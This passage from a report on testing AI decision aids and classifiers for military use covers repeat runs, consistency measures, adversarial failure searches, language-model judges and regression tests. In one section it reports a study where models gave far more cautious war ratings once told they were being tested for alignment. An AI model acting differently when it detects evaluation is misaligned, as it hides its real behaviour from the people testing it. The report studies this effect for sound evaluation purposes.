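To avoid this, analysts can calculate one success rate for each condition and base the margin of error on how much those rates differ. They can also resample whole conditions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes 507 business tasks for AI agents, each run 20 times. It calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing tasks at random and keeping each task's 20 results together. The intervals therefore reflect the variation among the 507 tasks, without counting all 10,140 runs as independent evidence.

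### The all-k success rate

The all-k success rate can capture some of the difference between A and B in a single number. It is the probability that *k* repeat runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench* for testing AI agents, calling it pass^k. They contrasted it with an older measure, pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds.

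*Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the all-k success rate for one task as *p*ᵏ, provided the runs are independent and the success probability *p* stays constant. Analysts have to calculate *p*ᵏ for each task before averaging across tasks. System A's rate for eight runs is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. System B's is 0.90, because it succeeds every time in nine-tenths of its conditions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
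| Average success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All of eight runs succeed | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| At least one of eight runs succeeds | nearly 1.00 | 0.90 |

At least one success is enough when someone can check the answers and keep a good one, as programmers do when they test several versions of a program. It is of little use to a headquarters that sends out its first answer as an order. But B's high all-k success rate shows only that its failures are concentrated in particular conditions, and those may be the ones that matter most, so the rate doesn't make B the better system.

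To estimate the all-k rate, testers run each task at least *k* times and calculate what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes. Suppose a task succeeds in nine of ten runs, and testers want the rate for *k* = 8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten, and nine of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 9/45, or 20%.

For a task with a true success probability of 90%, the chance of succeeding in all of eight runs is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and over many ten-run tests this method's estimates average the same 43%. A single estimate can look too low, but about a third of the time the task succeeds in all ten runs and gets an estimate of 100%. Simply raising each observed success rate to the eighth power would give estimates that average 55%, which is too high.

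### How consistent AI agents have been

Yao and colleagues built a simulated customer-service desk where an agent talks to a customer, looks up records and makes changes such as returning an order. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the information they asked for. On 115 retail tasks, the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of single runs. Its chance of succeeding in all eight runs of the same task was below 25%.

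These two figures show that the agent was somewhere between A and B. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. If it had always succeeded at 61% of the tasks and always failed at the rest, the rate of eight straight successes would have been 61%. So it could do some tasks reliably and others only sometimes.

A second language model played the customer and caused some of the variation. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero but the customer's to one, so the customer worded the same request differently each time. That variation is appropriate for testing a customer-service agent, which has to cope with different people. A military team that wanted to measure only the agent's run-to-run variation would need to replay identical messages in each trial.

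Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it. They used 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The original airline set had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.

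They measured consistency by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the task's observed success rate, and averaging the results. A task that always gives the same result scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. System B would score 1 and system A would score 0.64 in the long run. With only five runs per task, A would average 0.71, because a short series often looks more consistent than the system is. A system that fails at everything would also score 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

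Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models. Over the 24 months, accuracy improved much faster than a combined reliability score, which also covered reworded instructions and whether a model's confidence matched its results. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The study used only two sets of tasks and one way of building the agent for each, so results for other agents could be quite different.

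Another experiment points the other way. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a weaker and a stronger model diagnosed the causes of faults, three times per case. The stronger model's main advantage was consistency. It raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the method, but reduced the share solved in some runs and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the tasks and measures differ, but they make it hard to say whether more capable models will generally be more consistent. With the weaker model, three runs of one method over the same cases scored 62%, 69% and 76%, while a rival method's runs ranged from 66% to 71%, so either method could have scored higher if each had been run only once.

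Several other measurements from 2026 show how much an average can hide:

| Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | 507 business tasks, 20 runs each | Kimi-K3 solved 94% of tasks at least once, but its estimated all-20 success rate was 18% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Same tasks | GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success (58%) but second on the all-20 rate (47%) |
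| *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) | 73 aircraft emergency tasks, three runs each, 12 models | 31% of the pairings of a model with a task gave both successes and failures |
| *ChiProgramBench* (2026) | 18 circuit-rebuilding tasks, two runs each | Claude Opus 5.5 passed both runs on 33% of tasks |

GPT-6 Astra behaved much more like system B on the business tasks. If its chance of success had been 58% on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row. But the all-20 figures are probably too high, because the researchers estimated them by raising observed success rates to the 20th power. For a task with a true success probability of 90%, this method gives an average estimate of 26%, but the real chance of 20 straight successes is 12%.

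The aircraft tasks, in which a model carries out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, are the closest of these to military use. Two of the models tested on them resemble A and B. Their success rates were nearly equal, at 58.9% and 59.4%, but the first succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks and the second on 42.5%. The gap is only six tasks out of 73, so it could partly be luck. When a model left out a required step in a failed run, it had often carried out that step in another run of the same task. This was true of more than half the missing steps for ten of the 12 models, which evidently could do those steps but didn't always do them.

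In *ChiProgramBench*, two models got similar scores from run to run only because they scored near zero both times. The sample is also small. When researchers told GPT-6 Astra what each circuit was for, the share of tasks it passed twice rose from 27.8% to 38.9%, or from five tasks to seven.

An all-k rate can also stay the same when a new version of a system becomes reliable at one task and unreliable at another. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds statistical tests that compare repeated runs task by task, so that gains on some tasks don't hide losses on others.

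### Designed experiments with repeat runs

Agent benchmarks treat each task separately, but military testers usually want to know which factors cause success or failure. To find out, they can add repeat runs to a designed experiment. The missile test described earlier had eight conditions, one for each combination of range, dust and target movement. If the team fires two missiles in each condition, the difference between the two shots can only come from run-to-run variation. The team can use the eight pairs to estimate that variation and judge whether dust has a bigger effect than chance would produce. The second set of shots also reduces the standard error of each factor's estimated effect by about 30%.

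Repeat runs also let testers find out what makes a system less consistent. Suppose the missile's camera software takes five seconds on average to lock onto a vehicle in both clear air and dust, but the standard deviation is half a second in clear air and two seconds in dust. Testers who compared only the averages would miss the effect of dust. If a vehicle is in the open for eight seconds and the lock times follow a bell curve, the software will almost never be too late in clear air, but will be too late about 7% of the time in dust.

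To catch this, analysts fit one equation that predicts the average from the test factors and another that predicts the standard deviation. The second equation needs more data. The estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 35% with five runs in a condition, and still by about 16% with 20. Analysts can improve the estimate by pooling conditions, for instance by comparing all the dusty shots with all the clear ones. The Department of Defense similarly advises testers who check a simulation against live results to compare the spread as well as the average.

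Pass/fail results need a different treatment, because the success probability in a condition already determines the run-to-run variation there. Analysts fit a model that gives each condition its own success probability. Known factors explain part of the differences between these probabilities, and a random term covers the rest. If that term is large, something the testers didn't record is affecting the results.

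### Failures between the test points

The Department of Defense raised a serious objection to designed experiments for AI in its February 2025 guidebook. In these experiments, testers fit an equation to the results at the tested conditions and use it to predict results between them. A machine-learning component's responses may change abruptly between those conditions, so the variation measured at them may not show how far off the predictions are. The guidebook concludes that designed experiments "tend to overestimate the predictability" of these systems and miss their worst failures.

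Suppose a drone's vehicle detector misses nearly every vehicle when the sun is between 22 and 27 degrees above the horizon, because sunlight reflects off windscreens. A team tests the detector with the sun at 10, 40 and 70 degrees, and it finds at least 95% of vehicles each time. A curve fitted to these results predicts about 95% at 25 degrees. More repeat runs at the same three angles would make the team more confident in the curve without revealing the failure.

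The objection applies only to predictions about untested conditions and to averages calculated from those predictions. If testers choose sun angles at random from those they expect in use, the share of successes is a fair estimate of average performance, however jagged the response is, because it doesn't rely on a fitted curve. The Department of Defense accepts that traditional designed experiments may still characterise average performance, but it doesn't report how often predictions from such experiments have been wrong for military AI.

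Random sampling often misses failures that occur in only a few conditions. If a detector fails in one condition out of a thousand, 200 random trials have an 82% chance of missing the failure.

### Searching for failures

To address this, the department recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, often with different methods. For the worst case it recommends adversarial testing, in which testers look for conditions that make the system fail. An automated search usually runs in a simulator. It starts with trials spread over many conditions and scores how close each one came to failure, for instance by how confident the detector was. It then runs new trials under conditions similar to those that scored worst, and repeats the process. In the sun example, the search might find that confidence was slightly lower at 30 degrees than at 40, and keep testing lower values until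 it reached the gap.

In a related method, testers look for boundaries, where a small change in conditions produces a large change in the system's response. They can then run their expensive field trials near those boundaries instead of where they already know the system will succeed or fail. The Department of Defense recommends alternating between large batches of cheap simulated trials and a few realistic ones. If the results differ, the simulation is usually wrong, and the team should fix it before searching further.

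All the automated tools that the February guidebook discusses need a simulator that officials have accredited, or approved for that purpose. A simulator without windscreen reflections would never reveal the gap at 25 degrees, and one with unrealistic shadows might produce failures that never happen outdoors. For some trained models, mathematical methods can calculate a limit on the worst error without a search.

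Testers who search for a system's weaknesses also have to repeat runs. In a search of system A, about one trial in ten would fail, and the program would list "bad" conditions that were no worse than any others. Rerunning each reported failure, perhaps ten times, shows whether the condition is a real weak spot. In system B, the same failure would recur every time.

The failure rate in a search doesn't estimate how often the system will fail in the field. If 150 of the detector's 500 simulated trials fail during a search, the 30% failure rate reflects how well the search program picked hard conditions. A better program might have produced 60% with the same detector. A search with no failures doesn't prove the system is safe either, since the program may have looked in the wrong places.

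To estimate how often a weak spot will cause failures, testers need to know how often the system will encounter it and how often it fails there. If weather and flight records show that 2% of flights have the sun in the gap and windscreens facing the drone, and random trials within those conditions fail 80% of the time, this weakness will cause failures on about 1.6% of flights. Testers would still have to add failures from all other causes. If the search program chooses conditions with known probabilities, testers can also correct its results by giving less weight to conditions it picked more often than they occur in use, but many search programs don't choose conditions with known probabilities.

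### Weighting conditions by expected use

An average success rate depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 pictures of cats and 900 of dogs and reports 86%. Both calculations are correct. In Germany, where the classifier will be used, there are about three dogs for every four cats, so its accuracy for German users is 90.7%.

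A common way of choosing software tests is to cover every combination of two or three factors with as few cases as possible. This is a good way to find faults, but it tests rare and common conditions about equally often, so the share of tests passed doesn't estimate performance in use.

Wiesbrock proposes describing a system's operational design domain, the range of conditions it is meant to work in, together with how often each condition occurs. His main example is a self-driving train that has to detect obstacles. Engineers first list everything relevant the train could meet, such as types of track, signals, weather and vehicles on crossings, and divide each property into classes, for instance short, medium and long distances. Each combination of classes is one kind of situation. The engineers then estimate how common each property is and state which properties depend on each other, as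 snow depends on the season. A program calculates the probability of every combination, and testers draw test cases according to those probabilities.

The binomial calculations from the previous section then apply to a stated mix of conditions if four assumptions hold. The list of situations must be complete, because tests will never include a situation that is missing from it. The engineers must know how often the listed situations occur. Each test must have a clear pass or fail result. The system should also be equally likely to fail in any two situations of the same class.

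Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly achieve this last condition in practice, and recommends dividing the classes as finely as they can. The condition matters when testers pick values from a class in different proportions from those found in real use. If "medium distance" covers 100 to 300 metres and the program picks any distance in that range with equal probability, but real obstacles mostly appear at around 280 metres, the test will give the wrong answer unless the detector works equally well throughout the range. Testers who have recordings from real journeys can avoid the problem by drawing at random from the recordings in each class.

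He also argues that even a rough model of how often conditions occur is better than none, and reports that his experiments support this. The argument is plausible for a railway, which runs the same routes every day, but less so for an army preparing for its next war.

Testers can deal with some of this uncertainty by publishing results for each type of condition, so that planners can apply their own weights. Suppose a drone finds vehicles in 69 of 70 trials in open country, 18 of 20 in woodland and 6 of 10 in towns. Its overall success rate is 93%. If commanders expect half the missions to be in towns, 30% in woodland and 20% in open country, the estimated success rate falls to 77%.

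The standard error also rises, from about 2 percentage points to 8, because half of the new estimate depends on ten trials. A team that expects the mix to change can run more trials in towns than their current share of missions justifies, then give each of those trials less weight in today's average. It should do the same for any condition an enemy could create at will, because past frequency is a poor guide to how often the condition will occur once the enemy knows it works.

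## Deciding which differences between responses are failures

The calculations so far take the result of each trial as given, but someone has to decide whether it was a success. That is easy when a missile either hits or misses a vehicle, but harder when the headquarters program names the northern bridge in one summary and lists both bridges in the next. Testers need a scoring rule, which is a procedure for deciding whether a response is acceptable. They should write it before they see any responses, because otherwise they could adjust it until the system passes.

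A difference between two responses may be harmless, or it may make one response better while both remain acceptable. It counts against the success probability only if it makes a response unacceptable.

### Routes, targets and summaries

Suppose a program plans routes for a supply convoy, which must arrive within 150 minutes and stay off a bridge too weak for its trucks. If the program picks the valley road in one run and the ridge road in another, and both take about 100 minutes, the difference is harmless. A route that takes 140 minutes still meets the time limit, but it is lower quality because it burns more fuel and leaves the trucks exposed for longer. A route over the weak bridge is a failure, however fast it is.

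Pass/fail scores discard most of the information about quality. With a 150-minute limit, for example, a 149-minute route gets the same score as a 100-minute route but the opposite score from a 151-minute one. Testers should also record the travel times and report their average and spread.

Whether a difference is harmless also depends on how people use the responses. If two convoys ask for routes separately, the program may send them in opposite directions along the same single-lane road. Each route would pass a test on its own, but the convoys would block each other. However, a convoy that takes the same road every day is easy to ambush, so a commander may want the routes to vary.

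Fewer differences are harmless in target identification. If the targeting aid labels a vehicle "T-72" in one run and "tank" in the next, the crew may not care. Labelling an ambulance as a tank is a failure, and so is missing a tank, though the consequences are different. Testers need a separate rule for the answer "unknown". It is sensible when smoke hides the vehicle, but an aid that always gave it would be useless, even though it would never misidentify an ambulance.

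The staff officer's summary is the hardest to score. Two differently worded summaries are equally good if the commander would draw the same conclusions from both. If the patrol reports point clearly to the northern bridge, a summary that lists both bridges as equally likely could lead the commander to split the defending force, and testers might reasonably fail it. If the reports are ambiguous, listing both bridges is correct and naming only one overstates the evidence. Testers therefore have to compare each summary with the reports, because comparing the summaries with each other won't show which is right.

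### O'Brien's consistency test

Buyers sometimes ask for "near deterministic behavior" from systems built on language models. The repeated-prompt test that O'Brien proposes is less strict, since the wording may differ as long as the answers stay acceptable. Besides scoring each response, testers count how many unique ones they have received as the repeats accumulate. Results for four prompts might look like this (figures invented):

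| Prompt | Unique responses in 20 runs | Acceptable responses | What the testers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the unit's call sign | 1 | 20 | Steady and right |
| List the bridges in the sector | 1 | 0 | Steady and wrong |
| Summarise the patrol reports | 20 | 20 | Varied but harmless |
| Recommend where to defend | 4 | 13 | Switches between acceptable and unacceptable |

Testers need the scores as well as the count, because a test that only checked for switching would miss a program that always omits the same bridge from its list.

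O'Brien suggests relating consistency to the difficulty of the task. Testers break each user's job into mental steps and rank them, for example with Bloom's revised taxonomy, a scale from education research ranging from remembering facts to creating something new. Responses to simple tasks, such as defining a word, may be consistently right or consistently wrong, while responses to harder tasks, such as summarising, are likely to vary more. The ranking helps testers decide how many times to repeat each task. It also keeps them from reporting a single consistency figure for a program that looks things up consistently but gives erratic advice.

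Some prompts should have no answer in the documents the program searches, so that "I don't know" is the correct response. Testers can also follow an answer with "Are you sure?", a method O'Brien takes from earlier research, to see whether the program changes a correct answer. This follow-up changes the test conditions, so testers should report its results separately from those of trials that only repeat the original prompt.

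Consistency gives some indication of whether an answer is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by AI agents built on four models, and all four were more often correct on questions where they behaved consistently. A scoring error initially made this pattern seem to reverse for three of the models on the hardest questions. The program that compared answers with the answer key had rejected some correct ones because the wording was different, such as two names in another order. With a better matching rule, the reversal disappeared.

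### Language models in a simulated crisis

Counting unique responses works for call signs but not for long summaries, which nearly always differ in wording even when they mean the same thing. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tried to measure differences in meaning automatically in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They gave models an invented crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked what the US president should do. The models answered in their own words, whereas earlier wargame studies had made models choose from a list of actions.

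The study is two years old, and developers have since released several generations of models. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers ran 20 simulations per model, and in each one they collected 20 responses to the same prompt at a temperature of 1.0.

The researchers compared the responses using BERTScore, which turns each token into a list of numbers representing its meaning in context, then matches it with the most similar token in the other text. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The researchers subtracted this score from 1 to get an inconsistency score, and averaged it over all 190 pairs of responses in a simulation. To interpret the scores, they tested the method on texts they had altered in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, reordering words or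 sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping most of the wording gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two texts differed in meaning.

All five models gave responses that differed in meaning. GPT-4 varied most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied least. Responses became more alike when the prompt asked about a specific incident, perhaps because there were fewer sensible things to recommend. Lowering the temperature also made the OpenAI models more consistent, but even at 0.2 their responses differed more than would be expected of texts with similar meanings.

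Shrivastava and colleagues then set the temperature to zero and wrote 20 versions of the prompt that all meant the same thing. In three of the four OpenAI models, rewording caused about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2 had caused with an unchanged prompt, and in GPT-4 it caused less. These results support the abstract's claim that equivalent rewordings can cause more inconsistency than sampling does, but only for very low temperatures. Prompts that also changed the countries, the crisis or the model's role caused more inconsistency, about as much as a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8 in most of the models.

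Two responses can have a high inconsistency score and both be acceptable. The paper prints two answers from GPT-4 that scored 0.73, about twice the average for texts with deliberately changed meanings. Both turned to the United Nations and strengthened the same naval force. One withdrew a damaged destroyer and held back further troops, while the other spent $200 million on automated defences and let sailors use flares and sound cannons. A president might find both acceptable. Two orders that are identical except for the word "not" in one of them could get a much lower score, though confusing them would be a disaster.

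### Newer models and fixed choices

More recent studies find that responses still vary, although they measure the variation differently. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. They ran each prompt five times at a temperature of 1. The test was multiple-choice, so it doesn't directly repeat the 2024 experiment.

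In the scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. All five runs agreed on only 43% of these prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. That share ranged from 13% for Google's Gemini to 42% for DeepSeek. Fixed choices let evaluators count important differences, such as one between a nuclear and a non-nuclear option, separately from smaller ones, which a similarity score can't do. But they can also leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time.

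Gemini was the most consistent model on these scenarios, but it recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. The benchmark doesn't define correct answers, so even a switch between nuclear and non-nuclear options can't be counted as a failure until someone decides which responses a scenario permits.

Two other studies show how much a prompt's wording can affect responses. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen 3 model with reworded questions. Larger versions, and versions that wrote out their reasoning first, changed their answers less often, but considerable instability remained. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model rated 32 scenarios ten times, then did the same with an added sentence saying it was being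 tested for alignment with human values. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The average for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to 0.06, with almost every answer at zero.

A test prompt that reveals its purpose can make a model look more cautious and more consistent than it would be in a headquarters. Chupilkin recommends comparing prompts that openly mention the evaluation with prompts that make it less obvious.

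### When the judge makes mistakes

Scoring thousands of summaries takes a lot of officers' time, so developers often use a second language model as the judge. O'Brien thinks this may suit tasks with only one correct answer, such as recalling a fact. For summaries and anything that requires reasoning, she recommends a jury of human experts. She points to two studies, by the BBC and the *Columbia Journalism Review*, whose questionnaires and scoring methods military testers could adopt with few changes.

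Experts disagree too. In the nuclear study, two specialists independently classified 40 of the alternatives that models had proposed themselves, and they disagreed about whether eight of them matched the model's usual answer. Jurors should therefore score each response on their own before discussing it, without knowing which version of the system produced it. If they often disagree in a practice round, the scoring rule may be too vague, and the team should rewrite it before the real test.

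If a judge makes mistakes at a known rate, testers can correct for them. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good responses and 10% of bad ones, and *s* is the true success rate. The judge's pass rate will be

0.95 × *s* + 0.10 × (1 − *s*)

If the judge passes 90% of responses, this expression equals 0.90, and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (0.90 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.94

The true success rate is about 94%, higher than the observed rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, first published in 1978, to language-model judges. They show that the direction of the error depends on how good the system is. With this judge, the results would be:

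| True success rate | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 86.5% |
| 100% | 95% |

Because the judge passes some bad responses and rejects some good ones, a weak system looks better than it is and a strong system looks worse. If testers compared the raw pass rate with a 95% pass mark, they could reject a perfect system almost half the time.

Testers estimate the judge's error rates by having people score a sample of the responses it scores. This sample often limits the precision of the final estimate. Suppose the judge passes 900 of 1,000 responses, and its error rates are estimated from 100 good and 100 bad responses that people have labelled. The method used by Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 90 to 100% for the share of responses that are good. If testers knew the error rates exactly, the interval would be about 92 to 96%.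 Having the judge score another 10,000 responses would barely help, but having people label more good responses would. Most of this system's responses are good, so the uncertainty comes mainly from how often the judge rejects good responses.

The correction can mislead testers who compare two systems. Suppose the old headquarters program succeeds 83% of the time and its replacement 80%, but the replacement writes so fluently that the judge passes 30% of its bad summaries instead of 10%. Testers who apply the judge's error rates on the old program to both would estimate 83% for the old program and 85% for the new, and choose the wrong one.

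In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this kind of reversal in real data. On a set of biology questions, one judge's pass rate was 38 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when it scored one model, but only 9 points higher when it scored another. A corrected comparison on those questions gave a difference in the wrong direction with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system before relying on shared ones. If a judge passes good and bad responses at nearly the same rate, the correction divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result.

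When a judge reports no failures, the system may have none, or the judge may be missing them all. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of AI agents that handle transactions, points out that the correction can't recover the true failure rate in this case without independent human scores.

### When the judge varies

A language-model judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, shuffling which answer came first. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. This was a hard test, because the pairs were deliberately close in quality and the models were not the strongest available. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that the most reliable judge on one benchmark gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of cases.

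If the judge's errors are random and its error rates stay the same, its inconsistency doesn't bias the corrected average, because those rates already include it. But it can ruin a test of whether the system switches between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Suppose a perfect system answers a prompt eight times and the judge randomly rejects 5% of good responses. The judge will pass all eight only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). On the other 34% of prompts, the system will appear to switch even though all its answers were acceptable.

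To separate the two sources, testers can save each response and have the judge score it several times. Any change in the verdict then comes from the judge. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), a study of software-engineering tasks, scored each output five times this way. On a five-point scale, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged about 0.26 for GPT-5.2 and 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

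Taking a majority vote reduces a judge's random errors and makes it more consistent, but it improves accuracy only on responses the judge usually scores correctly. In Yagubyan's experiment, it took 11 votes, on average, for the majority to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time. If a judge scores a particular response wrongly 20% of the time, a majority of 11 independent votes will be wrong only about 1% of the time. But if it scores the response wrongly 80% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 99% of the time.

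### Turning "consistent" into a requirement

Suppose a buyer writes, "The decision aid shall produce consistent summaries." A contractor could meet this by fixing the random seed, even if the aid then gave the same wrong summary every time. Another contractor could fail because two good summaries used different words. A testable version has to settle several things (all the numbers here are invented):

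| Part of the requirement | Wording |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Testers draw sets of patrol reports at random from recent exercises. Staff officers word the requests as they would in an operation. The aid uses its field settings and starts each run with an empty memory. |
| Acceptable response | At least two of three officers, scoring separately, agree that the summary includes every enemy movement on the answer sheet and doesn't overstate the evidence. |
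| Success probability and confidence | At least 90% of summaries are acceptable, shown with 95% confidence. |
| Tolerated variation | Wording and order may vary. For at least 90% of report sets, five repeat runs all reach the same conclusion about the likely crossing point, shown with 95% confidence. |
| Severity | At most 1% of summaries invent an enemy unit or report a friendly unit as hostile, shown with 95% confidence. |

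The limit on variation covers summaries that are each acceptable but would lead two staffs to choose different bridges. It is stricter than it may look, because five runs have to agree. A buyer who only cares whether each summary is sound could omit the limit or use an all-k success rate instead.

Severe failures need their own limit because a single average can hide them. If testers gave each summary a mark out of ten and required an average of nine, a system could pass with 99 excellent summaries and one that directs artillery at friendly troops.

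That limit also determines most of the test's workload. By the binomial calculation, a test that allows no failures needs 29 report sets to support the 90% requirement, but 299 to support the 1% limit on severe failures. If three officers each spend five minutes on every summary, 299 summaries take about 75 hours of their combined time. Running 29 of the sets four more times adds 116 summaries, though one reader could check which crossing point each one names.

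In its guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense asks testers to help make requirements testable, which includes checking that a workable test program is possible. If the buyer in this example lowered the limit on severe failures from 1% to 0.1%, the test would need 2,995 report sets and about 750 hours of scoring. The exercises may not have produced that many sets, which the buyer would need to know before signing the contract.

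## Testing again when the system changes

Suppose the headquarters program passes its test, and a month later the contractor replaces the language model inside it with a newer one. The old version wrote acceptable summaries for 95% of report sets, and the updated version does so for 17 of the first 20. A program that still succeeded 95% of the time would score 17 or lower about 8% of the time, so the testers can't tell whether the new model is worse or the low score was due to chance.

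When a team retrains a classifier, fits a new camera or changes the chip, its existing test results come from an earlier version of the system. The team has to work out how far those results still apply.

An exact-match regression test is still useful in one situation, when a contractor claims only to have repackaged a frozen classifier. Engineers can feed 10,000 stored pictures to both copies on the same hardware, and a single different score disproves the claim. The test doesn't work for the headquarters program, whose wording changes from run to run even when the software stays the same, so testers have to compare how often the two versions succeed.

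### How many trials a comparison takes

The team first chooses the smallest fall it wants to detect, say from 95% to 90%. It then chooses how often it will accept a false alarm when nothing has changed, and how likely it wants to be to catch a real fall of that size. The second figure is called the power of the test. With a one-sided 5% error rate (the team only looks for a fall, and ignores improvements) and 80% power, the number of trials for each version is roughly

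*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new success probabilities. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard bell curve with 5% and 20% of the area to their right. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 340 trials of each version.

| Success probability falls from 95% to | Trials of each version |
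|---|---|
| 80% | about 60 |
| 85% | about 110 |
| 90% | about 340 |
| 93% | about 1,740 |
| 94% | about 6,400 |

Suppose the old version succeeds in 323 of 340 trials. The team should report a fall in the success rate if the new version succeeds at least 11 fewer times in 340 trials, because a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the versions were equally good. As before, the trials have to be independent, so running 34 report sets ten times each would not meet the requirement.

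If thousands of earlier trials have established that the old version succeeds 95% of the time, fewer than 200 trials of the new version are enough. Relying on the old trials is risky, though, because other conditions may have changed since then. The officers who score the summaries may have become stricter, or this month's exercises may be harder. It is safer to keep the old version in working order and alternate between the two, so that any such change affects both.

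Testers can also compare the old version with itself. If they split its trials into two groups at random and treat one group as the "new" version, they should get a false alarm about 5% of the time. If they compare Monday's trials with Friday's and keep finding differences, something they haven't controlled is changing during the week. Cooper and colleagues' prompt template, which silently inserted the date, could cause this.

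### When no fall shows up

A team that runs only 50 trials of each version has at best a one-in-four chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%. If the old version succeeds 48 times and the new one 45 times, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the same results are compatible with a fall of 14 percentage points, so it would be wrong to report that performance hasn't changed. A contractor who would rather not find a problem therefore has an incentive to prefer small tests.

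Buyers can remove this incentive by reversing the burden of proof. They can ask the contractor to show that the new version's success rate is at most, say, five percentage points lower than the old version's, instead of asking testers to show that it is lower. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If both versions really succeed 95% of the time, about 235 trials of each give the contractor an 80% chance of passing, and fewer trials reduce that chance.

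The comparison applies only to the two models tested. If a classifier does worse after retraining on extra photographs of desert vehicles, the cause may be variation between training runs rather than the photographs. To find out whether the new data helped, the developer has to train several models with it and several without it.

### Running both versions on the same inputs

Testers can often run fewer trials by giving both versions the same inputs. Suppose they replay 170 recorded scenes to the old and new versions of the targeting aid. Both versions succeed on most scenes and both fail on a few, so testers compare the versions on the remaining 12, where only one succeeds. The old version wins ten of these and the new one wins two. If the versions were equally good, each would win about half, and a split at least this lopsided against the new version would happen by chance only 2% of the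 time. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

Here 170 scenes can replace 340 because the two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same ones. Pairing helps less when responses vary between repeat runs. If a system has a 90% chance of success on every scene, two runs of the same version will disagree on 18% of scenes on average, and pairing does not reduce the number of scenes needed. Pairing helps most when a frozen classifier is tested on stored pictures, because every disagreement is then a real effect of the change.

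Comparing two versions of a system on the same stored inputs works well when the hardware changes. Engineers often compress a classifier to fit the small chip in a drone, storing its internal numbers less precisely. They can run the original and the compressed version on the same stored pictures and examine each one where the answers differ. If the answers differ on 60 of 10,000 pictures, and 45 of those show vehicles under trees, the engineers know to include vehicles under trees in the next test flights. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI requires testers to consider the effects of such compression.

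Testers should also compare the versions condition by condition, because gains in some conditions can hide losses in others. But with 200 conditions and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, up to ten on average would seem to get worse even if nothing had changed. Testers can run new trials in the flagged conditions and use only the new results to judge them, because they chose those conditions for their poor first results.

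### Automated reruns

A program that gets a new version every week needs a test that runs without much human effort. Typically, a computer runs a fixed set of tasks whenever a developer submits a change, and blocks the update if the success rate falls too far.

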